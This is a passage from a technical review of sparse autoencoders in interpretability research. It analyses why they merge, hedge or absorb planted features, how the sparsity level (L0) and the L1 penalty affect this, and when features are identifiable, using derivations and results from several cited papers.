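In the hierarchical setting, the latent's cosine similarity with f₂ was about a quarter of its similarity with f₁, in both the encoder and the decoder. The predicted 0.2 is a little low because it is based on an encoder that responds only to f₁. An encoder that also contains some f₂ activates more strongly when both features are present, so the optimal decoder contains more f₂.

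### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

Raising the L1 coefficient didn't help with the hierarchy. Since f₂ never fires without f₁, adding some f₂ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. Raising it didn't help with the negative correlation either, where the encoder's weight on f₂ is negative and can only reduce the latent's activation.

A positive correlation without a hierarchy is different because f₂ sometimes fires alone. An encoder that contains f₂ may then activate on those inputs too, which increases the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found clear mixing at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none at 0.1. They add that a higher coefficient prevents mixing only if the correlation is low enough.

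The paper's explanation accounts for the encoder but not the decoder, since the decoder column doesn't affect when the latent fires. If the latent fires only when f₁ is present, the best decoder column contains s = 0.1 of f₂ at any L1 coefficient, because the penalty shrinks the latent's contribution without changing its best direction. The paper nevertheless reports that the SAE learned the correct features at 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 is easy to miss in a plot, so a little mixing may have remained in the decoder.

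Either way, a sparsity penalty reduced merging here, whereas Till argues that it causes merging. The difference comes from the number of latents. An SAE with a spare latent can lower its penalty by using that latent for a combination of features. An SAE with only one latent has none to spare, and if that latent responds to two features, it fires more often.

### The best direction for a single latent

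To test whether squared error alone favours mixing, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss of a tied SAE with one latent, given a parent and a child feature. They moved the latent from the parent's direction to the child's and plotted the loss. The minimum always lay between the parent's direction and the diagonal.

The location of the minimum has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the parent fires alone and q the probability that both features fire. Let the latent be a unit vector w at an angle t from the parent's direction d₁ towards the child's direction d₂:

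w = cos t · d₁ + sin t · d₂

Without biases, the SAE reconstructs an input a as its projection onto w, so the squared error is ‖a‖² − (w · a)². For the two kinds of nonzero input this gives

Parent alone: 1 − cos² t = sin² t

Both features: 2 − (cos t + sin t)² = 1 − sin 2t

and the average error is

E(t) = p sin² t + q(1 − sin 2t)

Its derivative is p sin 2t − 2q cos 2t, which equals zero when

tan 2t = 2q / p

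Chanin and colleagues used p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, as in the absorption example above. With these frequencies, the best angle is about 17 degrees, and the error falls from 0.100 to about 0.070. Tilting the latent raises the error on inputs with the parent alone from 0 to 0.08, but lowers it on inputs with both features from 1 to 0.45. They also swapped the two frequencies, so that the parent fired more often with the child than without it. This makes the best angle 40 degrees, close to the 45 degrees of a fully composed latent.

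Some tilt is optimal if the child ever fires. Tilting the latent by a small angle t, in radians, adds about pt² to the loss and removes about 2qt, and the reduction is larger than the increase if t is small enough. This depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the plain length of the error, a small tilt would add about pt and remove about qt, so tilting slightly away from the parent would not reduce the loss as long as p was greater than q.

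The formula is a case of principal component analysis. The average error equals the total squared magnitude of the data minus wᵀMw, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of aaᵀ over the inputs. In coordinates along d₁ and d₂,

M = [ p + q, q ; q, q ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The best latent is therefore the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which is the leading principal direction of the data when one doesn't subtract the mean. The off-diagonal entry q, the frequency with which the features fire together, pulls this direction away from d₁. Elhage and colleagues' compressing networks stored a sum of correlated features for the same reason when they ran short of dimensions.

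Adding an L1 penalty barely changes the result. The penalty adds λ[(p + q) cos t + q sin t] to the loss, which at λ = 0.1 moves the optimum by less than 0.2 degrees, towards more mixing. The minimum did not visibly move in the plotted curves.

The formula also fits the trained SAE in the hierarchical setting. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the best latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, close to the reported quarter. Rare children have much less effect, and one that is active in 2% of its parent's firings tilts the latent by only about one degree. Strong hedging therefore requires either a child that is common relative to its parent or many missing features whose small contributions add up.

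### Giving the SAE a second latent

Testing whether a shortage of latents causes the mixing requires a control with enough latents. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with two latents on the positively and negatively correlated pairs, and both recovered the planted features perfectly. The run with positive correlation used an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the same value at which the single latent had mixed the features, so the extra latent accounts for the difference. The result also agrees with the previous section's estimate that the L1 penalty should tilt a latent in this setting by about 0.0003.

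Adding a second latent doesn't solve the problem for hierarchical features, because the SAE then has enough latents for absorption to occur. Making the SAE narrower to avoid absorption brings back hedging. This is a difficulty for Matryoshka SAEs, which train small SAEs nested inside larger ones.

These experiments use features at right angles, but features that overlap can merge even when they are uncorrelated. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs for models that handle both images and text. In its theoretical setting, features fire independently and very rarely, and a tied SAE activates one latent at a time. When there are too few latents, the best decoder columns are leading eigenvectors of sums of the features' second-moment matrices, so several features may share a latent that points along their leading common direction.

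When a single latent represents two equally frequent features of magnitude 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.15, pointing halfway between them gives a lower total error than matching one exactly, even if the features never fire together. If the latent matches one feature exactly, the other has a squared error of 0.98 when it fires. If the latent points halfway between them, each has a squared error of 0.425, for a total of 0.85. If the features are exactly orthogonal, both choices give a total of 1. The hedging experiments therefore need correlation partly because their feature directions are orthogonal.

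Lee and colleagues also point out that an SAE cannot use its dead latents, so one that looks wide enough may still have too few. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have too few latents, since even very wide ones appear to miss features.

### Enough latents but too low an L0

The same kind of mixing occurs in SAEs that have a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of planted features active per input, was 2. One feature, f₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional L0.

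With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive amount of f₀, but none of the other three features. When the correlations were −0.4 instead, the same latents gained a negative amount of f₀. The researchers started the runs with an L0 of 1.8 from the correct solution, so training moved the latents away from it.

They then kept L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its strength, and was absent at zero correlation. With correlations of 0.4 or −0.4, lowering L0 from 2.0 to 1.7 also increased the mixing. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the planted features. The pattern also appeared in runs with an L0 of 1.9 and slightly overlapping planted directions.

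The likely mechanism resembles hedging in the one-latent SAE. At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE has to leave out a tenth of the activations it needs, and BatchTopK leaves out the weakest in each batch, so f₀ is sometimes present while its latent is inactive. If f₀ and f₁ are positively correlated, this happens more often when f₁'s latent is active, so adding some f₀ to that latent lowers the average error. If they are independent, the activity of f₁'s latent carries no information about the missing f₀, and the decoder bias can supply the average missing amount.

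The paper includes a proof that a low L0 favours mixing, but it covers a somewhat different SAE, with tied weights, a fixed number K of active latents per input and no biases. Suppose that on some inputs latent i is active, feature j is present, and latent j is excluded because K others have larger activations. Tilting latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j then changes the average squared error by about

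−2ε · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ given A]

where A is the event just described and mᵢ and mⱼ are the two magnitudes. The costs of the tilt on all other inputs are proportional to ε², so they are negligible for small ε. The correct solution is therefore not even a local minimum.

According to this proof, mixing lowers the error if two features ever fire together, whether or not they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that for negatively correlated features the expectation changes sign and the SAE should mix in a negative amount. But the expectation can't change sign, because both magnitudes are positive whenever A occurs. The proof therefore implies positive mixing for any pair that meets its condition, whereas the experiments found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlations. They probably disagree because the proof leaves out biases. Without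 a bias, raw co-occurrence determines the best direction. Adding one lets the SAE account for a feature's average separately, so that only departures from independence affect the direction. The experiments are thus better evidence than the proof about how SAEs with biases behave.

The effect was more severe in a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, with the worst mixing in the latents for common features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

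Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a correct SAE from the planted directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, and on such a plot the mixed SAE would look better than the correct one at any L0 below the true value. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one, although their latents bore little resemblance to the planted features.

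A shortage of latents and a low L0 can also occur together. When the researchers gave the SAE only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent of their own.

### A limit on active latents is a sparsity constraint

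Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging, since the SAE again lacks the resources to represent each feature separately. A BatchTopK SAE has no sparsity penalty in its loss, so only the squared error pushes it to mix features. On this description, the result seems to support the view that reconstruction causes the mixing.

But the experimenter has still imposed sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes TopK as enforcing it "structurally", through the encoder's built-in limit on active latents. The five-feature experiment already had enough latents, and raising L0 from 1.8 to 2 removed the mixing, so the limit on active latents was a necessary part of the cause.

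This makes sparsity partly responsible again, but through a different mechanism from the one Till described. In Till's account, a composed latent lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. At a low L0, the SAE uses all the activations it is allowed, and mixing lowers the remaining reconstruction error. In the one-latent experiments, by contrast, relaxing sparsity could not have helped, because there was no other latent to activate.

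With hierarchical features, a low L0 can also produce the composed latents that Till expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate their proof with a tied SAE that has two latents and may activate only one per input. The first feature fires alone on 40% of inputs, both fire on another 40%, and the second never fires alone. Latents along the two planted directions give an average error of 0.4. Keeping the second latent fixed and mixing some of the second feature into the first latent lowers the error to 0.154. If both latents can change, the error reaches zero when one lies along d₁ and the other along (d₁ + d₂)/√2. This best solution has the same decoder directions as full absorption. Because only one latent can be active, the latent along d₁ is off when both features fire, so the encoder doesn't need the inhibitory weights that absorption requires in an L1 SAE.

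However, TopK and L1 are not interchangeable, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a consequence of this in GPT-2, whose activations have one dominant principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that component with either one latent aligned with it or several latents that each contain a little of it. Both give zero error if they fit within k, but using several latents requires a larger total activation. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE that averaged 64 active latents left L0 and the reconstruction error almost unchanged, but the share of the 50 most important latents that contained a small part of the dominant component fell from 93.6% to 73%.

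The experiment did not involve planted features, but it suggests why an L0 above the true value also leads to mixing. An SAE allowed more active latents than it needs can divide a feature among several of them without increasing its loss. A penalty on activation size would discourage this, much as it discouraged the single latent from responding to f₂.

### Choosing L0

The practical conclusion of *Sparse but Wrong* is that L0 has a correct value for a given SAE and dataset. To find it without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the decoder columns are to one another:

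c_dec = the mean of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two otherwise orthogonal latents contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same additional feature, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. Mixing a shared feature into many latents therefore raises c_dec, the average cosine similarity between latents. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there after the researchers reduced the space to 40 dimensions, which forced the planted directions to overlap.

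They found a similar minimum with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent outputs zero below its own learned threshold. These SAEs have a sparsity coefficient instead of a fixed L0, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients. A training method that lets L0 settle may need less careful tuning than one that fixes it in advance.

In language models, where the true L0 is unknown, the researchers compared c_dec with how well small sets of latents could classify text. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best just before that rise. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

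The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at identifying the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range above it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining it with tests on downstream tasks where these exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Language models may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

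### Hedging and absorption compared

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to squared error and absorption to the sparsity penalty. The two also change an existing latent differently when an SAE gains a latent for a feature it had missed. If the existing latent contained part of that feature because of hedging, its decoder column should lose that part. If the new latent causes absorption, the existing latent's encoder changes but its decoder column stays the same. Chanin and colleagues use this difference to estimate hedging in language models. The table also includes the mixing caused by a low L0, which shares some properties with both hedging and absorption.

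| | Hedging | Mixing at low L0 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Fewer latents than features | L0 below the true value | An L1 penalty or an L0 below the true value |
| Relation between features | Any correlation; overlapping directions can suffice | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or close to one |
| Features with their own latent | One of the two | Both | Both |
| Change in the latents | The latent gains a positive or negative part of the missing feature | Latents gain positive or negative parts of correlated features | The child's latent gains the parent's direction, and the parent's latent falls silent |
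| Encoder and decoder | Change in about the same way | Mixing shown in the decoder | Change in different ways |
| Squared error | Falls | Falls | Unchanged under L1; can fall under a limit on L0 |
| More latents | Remove it for merely correlated features | Do not remove it, since it occurs at full width | Make it worse |
| Less pressure towards sparsity | Does not remove it | Removes it once L0 reaches the true value | Does not remove it at any positive L1 coefficient |

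## The view that the data do not single out the planted features

An SAE receives only activation vectors, and a different list of features can often produce the same vectors. If that list describes the data at least as well as the planted features do, an SAE that learns it hasn't really failed. This is an objection to both views above, which treat the planted features as the right answer and try to explain why training misses them. Readers raised it in the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, whose data are simple enough to check the objection by hand.

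### Two exclusive pairs in two dimensions

Anders and colleagues planted four features in two exclusive sets, x₁ and x₂ in one, y₁ and y₂ in the other. Every input contained one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs were equally likely. To get the feature directions, they trained a compressing network with two hidden dimensions, of the kind that Elhage and colleagues used, and gave its hidden activations to the SAE. The network placed x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis, and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. Since the two features in a set never fired together, sharing an axis lost no information, and the four features were still distinct when the SAE received them.

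The SAEs had an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length 1. The researchers trained them over a grid of five learning rates and five L1 coefficients, from 0.01 to 1, on three kinds of data.

In the first kind, both features in an input had the same magnitude, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All five SAEs trained at a coefficient of 0.3 learned composed pairs such as x₂ with y₁, and only one found any planted features. Other settings did not fix this. With independent magnitudes, almost every SAE on the grid learned the composed pairs even more cleanly. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low coefficient found the planted features, but other runs reached a lower loss with composed pairs.

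The researchers anticipated the objection that an SAE can hardly be expected to learn features that never appear alone, so they also made data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature, again with independent magnitudes. SAEs trained on this data found the planted features more often, but not reliably, and with no clear trend in either setting. The post concludes that the L1 penalty causes SAEs to learn composed features, as Till had argued.

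### Testing the commenters' reply

One commenter replied that the plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and that nothing in the SAE's training data shows which pair the experimenter had in mind. The SAEs had found four directions in two opposite pairs, which the commenter counted as a success. Lawrence Chan argued that the data favour the diagonals, because these are the principal components of the two datasets that have no single-feature inputs. Evan Anders agreed that the true features of the equal-magnitude data were not the ones he had intended. He also accepted Chan's account of the data with independent magnitudes, and wrote that two exclusive sets were probably not the best way to study the problem.

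The concession was right for equal magnitudes. Every input lies on one of four half-lines at 45 degrees to the planted axes, so a single diagonal latent can rebuild it with the 29% lower L1 penalty calculated earlier. Principal component analysis does not explain this result, because the four half-lines are equally populated and the variance is therefore the same in every direction.

With independent magnitudes, the inputs fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted axes. Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of the other, so the covariance matrix is

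Cov = (1/3) · I

where I is the identity matrix. This again favours no axis, contrary to Chan's comment. The other commenter was also mistaken about these data, since a scatter plot would show the sides of the square. The planted axes are the ones along which the two coordinates vary independently, and a method that searches for independent coordinates, such as independent component analysis, could recover them.

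An SAE's training loss does not reward independence. Four latents in two perpendicular opposite pairs can rebuild every point in the plane exactly, whichever way they are turned, so the squared error gives no guidance and the L1 penalty decides. If the latents are turned by an angle t from the planted axes, the average sum of activations is

C(t) = (2 cos t + 1/cos t) / 3, for t between 0 and 45 degrees

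The mean L1 penalty is highest on the planted axes, at 1.00, and falls steadily to its lowest value, 0.94, on the diagonals. The variance is the same in every orientation, but a uniform coordinate is spread evenly over its range, whereas a diagonal coordinate combines two uniform numbers and is more often close to zero, where the L1 penalty is small.

Chan's conclusion therefore holds for an ordinary L1 SAE, and it explains why the composed runs had the lower loss. But the result supports Till's view better than the commenters' view, because the data do single out the planted axes and the L1 penalty is lower for other ones. A penalty on the number of active latents would not favor any pair of axes, because in two dimensions any pair describes a typical point with two numbers.

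Composed pairs lower the penalty by 29% when magnitudes are equal and by only 6% when they are independent, yet the pairs were cleaner in the second case, which Anders and colleagues found strange. The reason may be that equal-magnitude inputs, which lie on four half-lines, constrain the SAE less. Four latents can rebuild these inputs exactly if one lies anywhere in each quarter between neighbouring half-lines, whereas independent magnitudes fill the whole square, and rebuilding that requires opposite pairs.

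### Inputs with a single feature

Inputs with only one feature make the diagonals more expensive. To rebuild x₁ alone at magnitude a, diagonal latents have to add some of "x₁ with y₁" to some of "x₁ with y₂", so that the y parts cancel. This takes two activations with a sum of 1.41a, where a latent for x₁ would need one activation of a. If a fraction q of inputs contain a single feature, the average penalties under independent magnitudes are

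Planted axes: 1 − 0.5q

Diagonals: 0.943 − 0.236q

The preference switches at q = 0.22. With equal magnitudes, it would switch at 0.59.

| Data | L1 cost, planted axes | L1 cost, diagonals | Active latents, planted axes | Active latents, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal magnitudes, always a pair | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent magnitudes, always a pair | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent magnitudes, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

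Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the same trade-off with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save words by inventing "sidewalktree". They would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk when they want to mention a tree on its own.

When 75% of inputs contain a single feature, those inputs lie exactly along a planted direction, and both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents are lower when the latents match the planted features. Turning all four latents together from the diagonals towards the planted axes would steadily lower the penalty. The composed solutions in these data must therefore come from how the SAEs were trained, rather than from the L1 penalty, as the post claims, or from ambiguous data, as its critics might argue.

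### What the data can determine

Planted features are identifiable if no other list of features that satisfies the same assumptions could have produced the same data. Lists that differ only in the order or scale of their features count as the same.

Two features that always fire together in a fixed ratio are therefore not identifiable. If their magnitudes vary independently, the planted directions are visible as the edges of the data. But an objective based on reconstruction and the number of active latents does not single out those edges, because two latents that enclose a wider wedge can reconstruct every input with the same number of active latents. Peng and colleagues accordingly exclude features that always co-occur. Their main theorem on SAEs of limited width assumes that, for every pair, each feature is sometimes absent when the other is present.

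Colours and shapes can be ambiguous even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose every input contains one colour and one shape, both at magnitude 1. Add any vector v to all the colour directions and subtract it from all the shape directions:

(blue + v) + (square − v) = blue + square

Different sets of six directions can produce the same nine inputs, so the data do not determine which set was planted. The ambiguity would disappear if some colours appeared without a shape, or if the magnitudes of colour and shape varied independently.

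In a hierarchy, the data leave the child's direction open. If a child feature c never fires without its parent p, then for any number r

x_p d_p + x_c d_c = (x_p + r·x_c) d_p + x_c (d_c − r·d_p)

Peng and colleagues use this identity with r ≥ 0. The rewritten features then fire on the same inputs as the originals, so the data can still determine when each feature is present, but not the child's exact direction.

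Setting r = −1 gives the full absorption described earlier. When magnitudes are fixed, the absorbed latents reconstruct the vectors exactly and more sparsely than the planted features do, so someone who saw only the vectors would have good reason to prefer the absorbed latents. Peng and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, which would make the parent's activation, x_p − x_c, negative.

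*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that classical guarantees also require the feature directions to overlap little, because otherwise different sparse combinations of the same features can produce the same vector. The two-dimensional experiment is far from meeting this requirement, since x₁ and x₂ point in exactly opposite directions.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same decoder columns and activations, apart from order and sign. This definition doesn't require knowing the true features. They prove that agreement on the decoder alone is not enough, because for some decoders two different encoders reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

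They describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering true features, but agreement does not guarantee recovery. An SAE that learned the diagonals of the square in every run would meet their definition of agreement without finding any planted feature.

### A threshold for co-occurrence

Most correlated features sometimes fire apart, so a useful theory has to say how much co-occurrence is too much. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, propose a threshold based on

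ρ₂ = the largest value, over all pairs i ≠ j, of (inputs with both i and j) / (inputs with i)

This is the highest probability that any feature is present given that some other feature is. Their theorem requires ρ₂ to be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. It also assumes that

- each input contains at most a fixed, small number of features, with nonnegative magnitudes;
- a feature's average magnitude when present is not negligible;
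- the cosine similarity between any two directions approaches zero as n grows.

Any other list that satisfies these conditions must contain nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several directions that combine to give the original.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per input and an SAE with 2,048 latents. They trained the SAE with their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity with it above 0.946. For 256 features, 1/√n is 0.0625, and the share of features recovered dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached that value. Choosing the three features at random gives a ρ₂ of only about 0.008, so the method worked with considerably more co-occurrence than chance produces.

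The experiment can't show whether the features stopped being identifiable or the training method stopped finding them. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it gives only sufficient conditions, which don't cover data above the threshold. Results described earlier suggest that the threshold is not a general limit. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test with 50 features, 11 were active on average, so a typical feature fired on 22% of inputs. Even without correlations, ρ₂ would exceed 1/√50, or 0.14. An SAE with the correct L0 still learned all 50 features exactly, although their directions did not overlap, unlike those in the 48-dimensional test.

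Despite its name, the condition depends less on correlation than on how common features are. If features are independent, the probability of j given i is j's frequency, so the threshold limits how common any feature can be. With a million features, none could appear on more than one input in a thousand. A hierarchy always violates the condition because the parent is always present when the child is. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly guarantees full recovery only for features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Neither result covers the correlated features that researchers most want to understand.

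An SAE may also fail to find features that are identifiable. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that an SAE's simple encoder cannot in general compute the best sparse description of an input, even when theory guarantees that this description is unique.

### Whether SAE latents are canonical

Nobody has planted features in a language model, and there may be no uniquely correct list of features to recover. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided further). They doubt that an SAE of any width finds such a set.

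The earlier example of three colours and three shapes illustrates this view. A small SAE may learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one may learn nine, one for each combination. The extra width would then make the activations sparser, but the latents would no longer be atomic.

One study compared real SAEs of different widths by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, latents whose decoder columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Other latents mostly duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Some of these were similar to several of its latents at once, as one would expect of a composed latent.

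They then tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each column. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

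The meta-SAE results are good evidence that latents in a wide SAE share structure, but weaker evidence that they are composed of simpler parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so the parts it found left much of a typical latent unexplained. The four wrong candidates in the test were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. A language model might also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those for scientists and Germany. Elhage and colleagues' small networks gave correlated features overlapping directions when they had too few dimensions, and a meta-SAE would decompose such a direction in much the same way.

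Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from two text embedding models. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. They suggest that composed latents are typical of narrow SAEs and that the parts separate once an SAE is wide enough.

Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which favors using extra latents to represent combinations of features, whereas Peng and colleagues used TopK and raised k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. This difference may matter. In Peng and colleagues' data, the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at intermediate widths and then recovered, but the dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs also had 128 active latents. This fits the earlier finding that too low an L0 causes latents to mix features.

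The match rate does not prove that the persistent latents are atomic. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, which is just above that threshold. A common enough combination of features could also persist at every width.

### Why a user may still want the parts

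If the data support two descriptions equally well, the choice between them depends on what someone wants to do with the SAE. The commenter who defended the diagonals suggested that they might be acceptable as long as the SAE finds the full number of directions. Anders agreed that in the toy example one can recover a planted feature by adding half of one composed pair to half of another, but he doubted that this would work in a language model. An SAE there might have separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and he did not know how to get from these back to "the", if that is a real feature.

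The nine colour and shape latents cause the same trouble on a small scale. Detecting blue requires knowing that three separate latents involve it, and switching those latents off to remove blue from the activations also removes the circle, square or triangle. With ten exclusive sets of ten features, there would be 100 features but ten billion complete combinations, so no SAE could give each combination its own latent.

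Based on their results, Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several SAE widths and use whichever suits the task. This is reasonable when the task is known in advance and resembles the training data. It helps less when the input of interest combines features in a new way. If blue triangles never appeared in training, an SAE with composed latents has no latent for them, while one with separate latents for blue and triangle can represent them immediately.

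## Whether trained autoencoders reach the solution the objective prefers

The training objective can explain a trained SAE's latents only if training finds solutions close to those that minimize it. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Training found the calculated optimum almost exactly in the four-feature model of absorption but stopped well short of it in *Broken Latents*. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, some runs ended with composed pairs even though the planted features had the lower loss. Separating the effect of the objective from the effect of training requires knowing what an optimal SAE can contain.

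### Which latents can coexist at an optimum

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) analyses an idealised SAE that has no encoder. Each input gets whichever nonnegative latent activations minimise the loss, which is called exact coding. The loss is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty, with decoder columns of length 1, except that Dorrell writes the L1 coefficient as 2λ.

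The main result is a condition that every local optimum must meet. Let mⱼ be the mean activation of latent j over all inputs, and θᵢⱼ the angle between decoder columns i and j. Then for every latent i, and with L latents in all,

(m₁(1 − cos θᵢ₁), …, m_L(1 − cos θᵢ_L)) ∈ convex hull of {h : hᵢ = 0}

The convex hull here contains all weighted averages of the activation vectors of inputs on which latent i is inactive. If the decoder columns are at right angles, the left side is the list of the other latents' mean activations. The condition then requires that some weighted average of these vectors reproduce those means, so the other latents must not be too restricted when latent i is inactive.

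For two latents, the condition reduces to

low ≤ m₂(1 − cos θ) ≤ high

where low and high are the smallest and largest activations of latent 2 while latent 1 is silent. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

The upper limit follows from a small change to the SAE. If we subtract ε times latent 2's activation from latent 1's and add εw₁ to latent 2's decoder column, the reconstruction stays the same. Latent 1's mean activation falls by εm₂. The length of latent 2's column grows by about ε cos θ, and rescaling it to 1 raises latent 2's mean activation by εm₂ cos θ. Total mean activation therefore falls by εm₂(1 − cos θ). But latent 1's activation can't go below zero. If latent 2 sometimes fires at strength "high" while latent 1 is inactive, we have to raise latent 1 by ε × high on every input and subtract the excess through the decoder bias. The change lowers the loss only if the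 reduction in activation exceeds this increase. The opposite change gives the lower limit.

The table shows the test applied to three of the pairs from the earlier table on conditional firing, assuming one latent per planted feature and decoder columns at right angles. The last row reuses the hierarchical data, but with fully absorbed latents.

| Latents | Latent 2 while latent 1 is silent | m₂(1 − cos θ) | Passes? |
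|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pair | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Positively correlated pair | 0 to 1 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Parent and child | Always 0 | 0.05 | No |
| Parent and child, after absorption | 0 to 1.41 | 0.02 | Yes |

The hierarchical pair fails the condition because the "labrador" latent never fires without the "dog" latent. Low and high are then both zero, so the condition holds only if cos θ = 1, when the two decoder columns are identical. At any other angle, moving some of the parent's activation into the child's latent lowers the penalty without worsening reconstruction. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' proof of absorption and extends it to overlapping directions. After absorption, the two latents never fire together and satisfy the condition. Feature splitting has the same effect when it replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones that never fire together. Latents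 for mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition at any angles if at least half the inputs contain none of the categories.

A pair of features that almost always fire together still passes if each occasionally fires at full strength without the other, because high is then large. But if the features are never both absent, so that feature 2 always has at least some strength when feature 1 is missing, low is above zero, and the pair fails when the two directions are closely aligned.

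Dorrell tested these predictions by training dictionaries with two latents on pairs of features that were independent, strongly correlated or never both absent. Dorrell also varied the angle between the planted directions. The latents mixed the features substantially only where the condition ruled out the planted pair. The experiment did not include a hierarchical pair.

Passing the test is necessary for a set of latents to be optimal, but not sufficient. The derivation above covers only changes that leave the reconstruction intact, whereas an SAE can also lower its loss by allowing a small error on rare inputs. The pair described earlier, in which one feature fires alone in only 5% of its appearances, passes the test, yet the L1 penalty tilts its latent considerably. In the square of exclusive pairs from the previous section, latents along the planted axes also pass, but they sit at a maximum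 of the L1 penalty, so turning them in either direction lowers the loss.

### What the residual may contain

A similar condition covers features that have no latent and so remain in the residual, the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose a missing feature fires at magnitude 1 on a fraction q of inputs, sometimes with latent i and sometimes without it. An optimal dictionary can leave it out only if its cosine similarity with latent i's column satisfies

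−λ/q ≤ cos ≤ λ/(1 − q)

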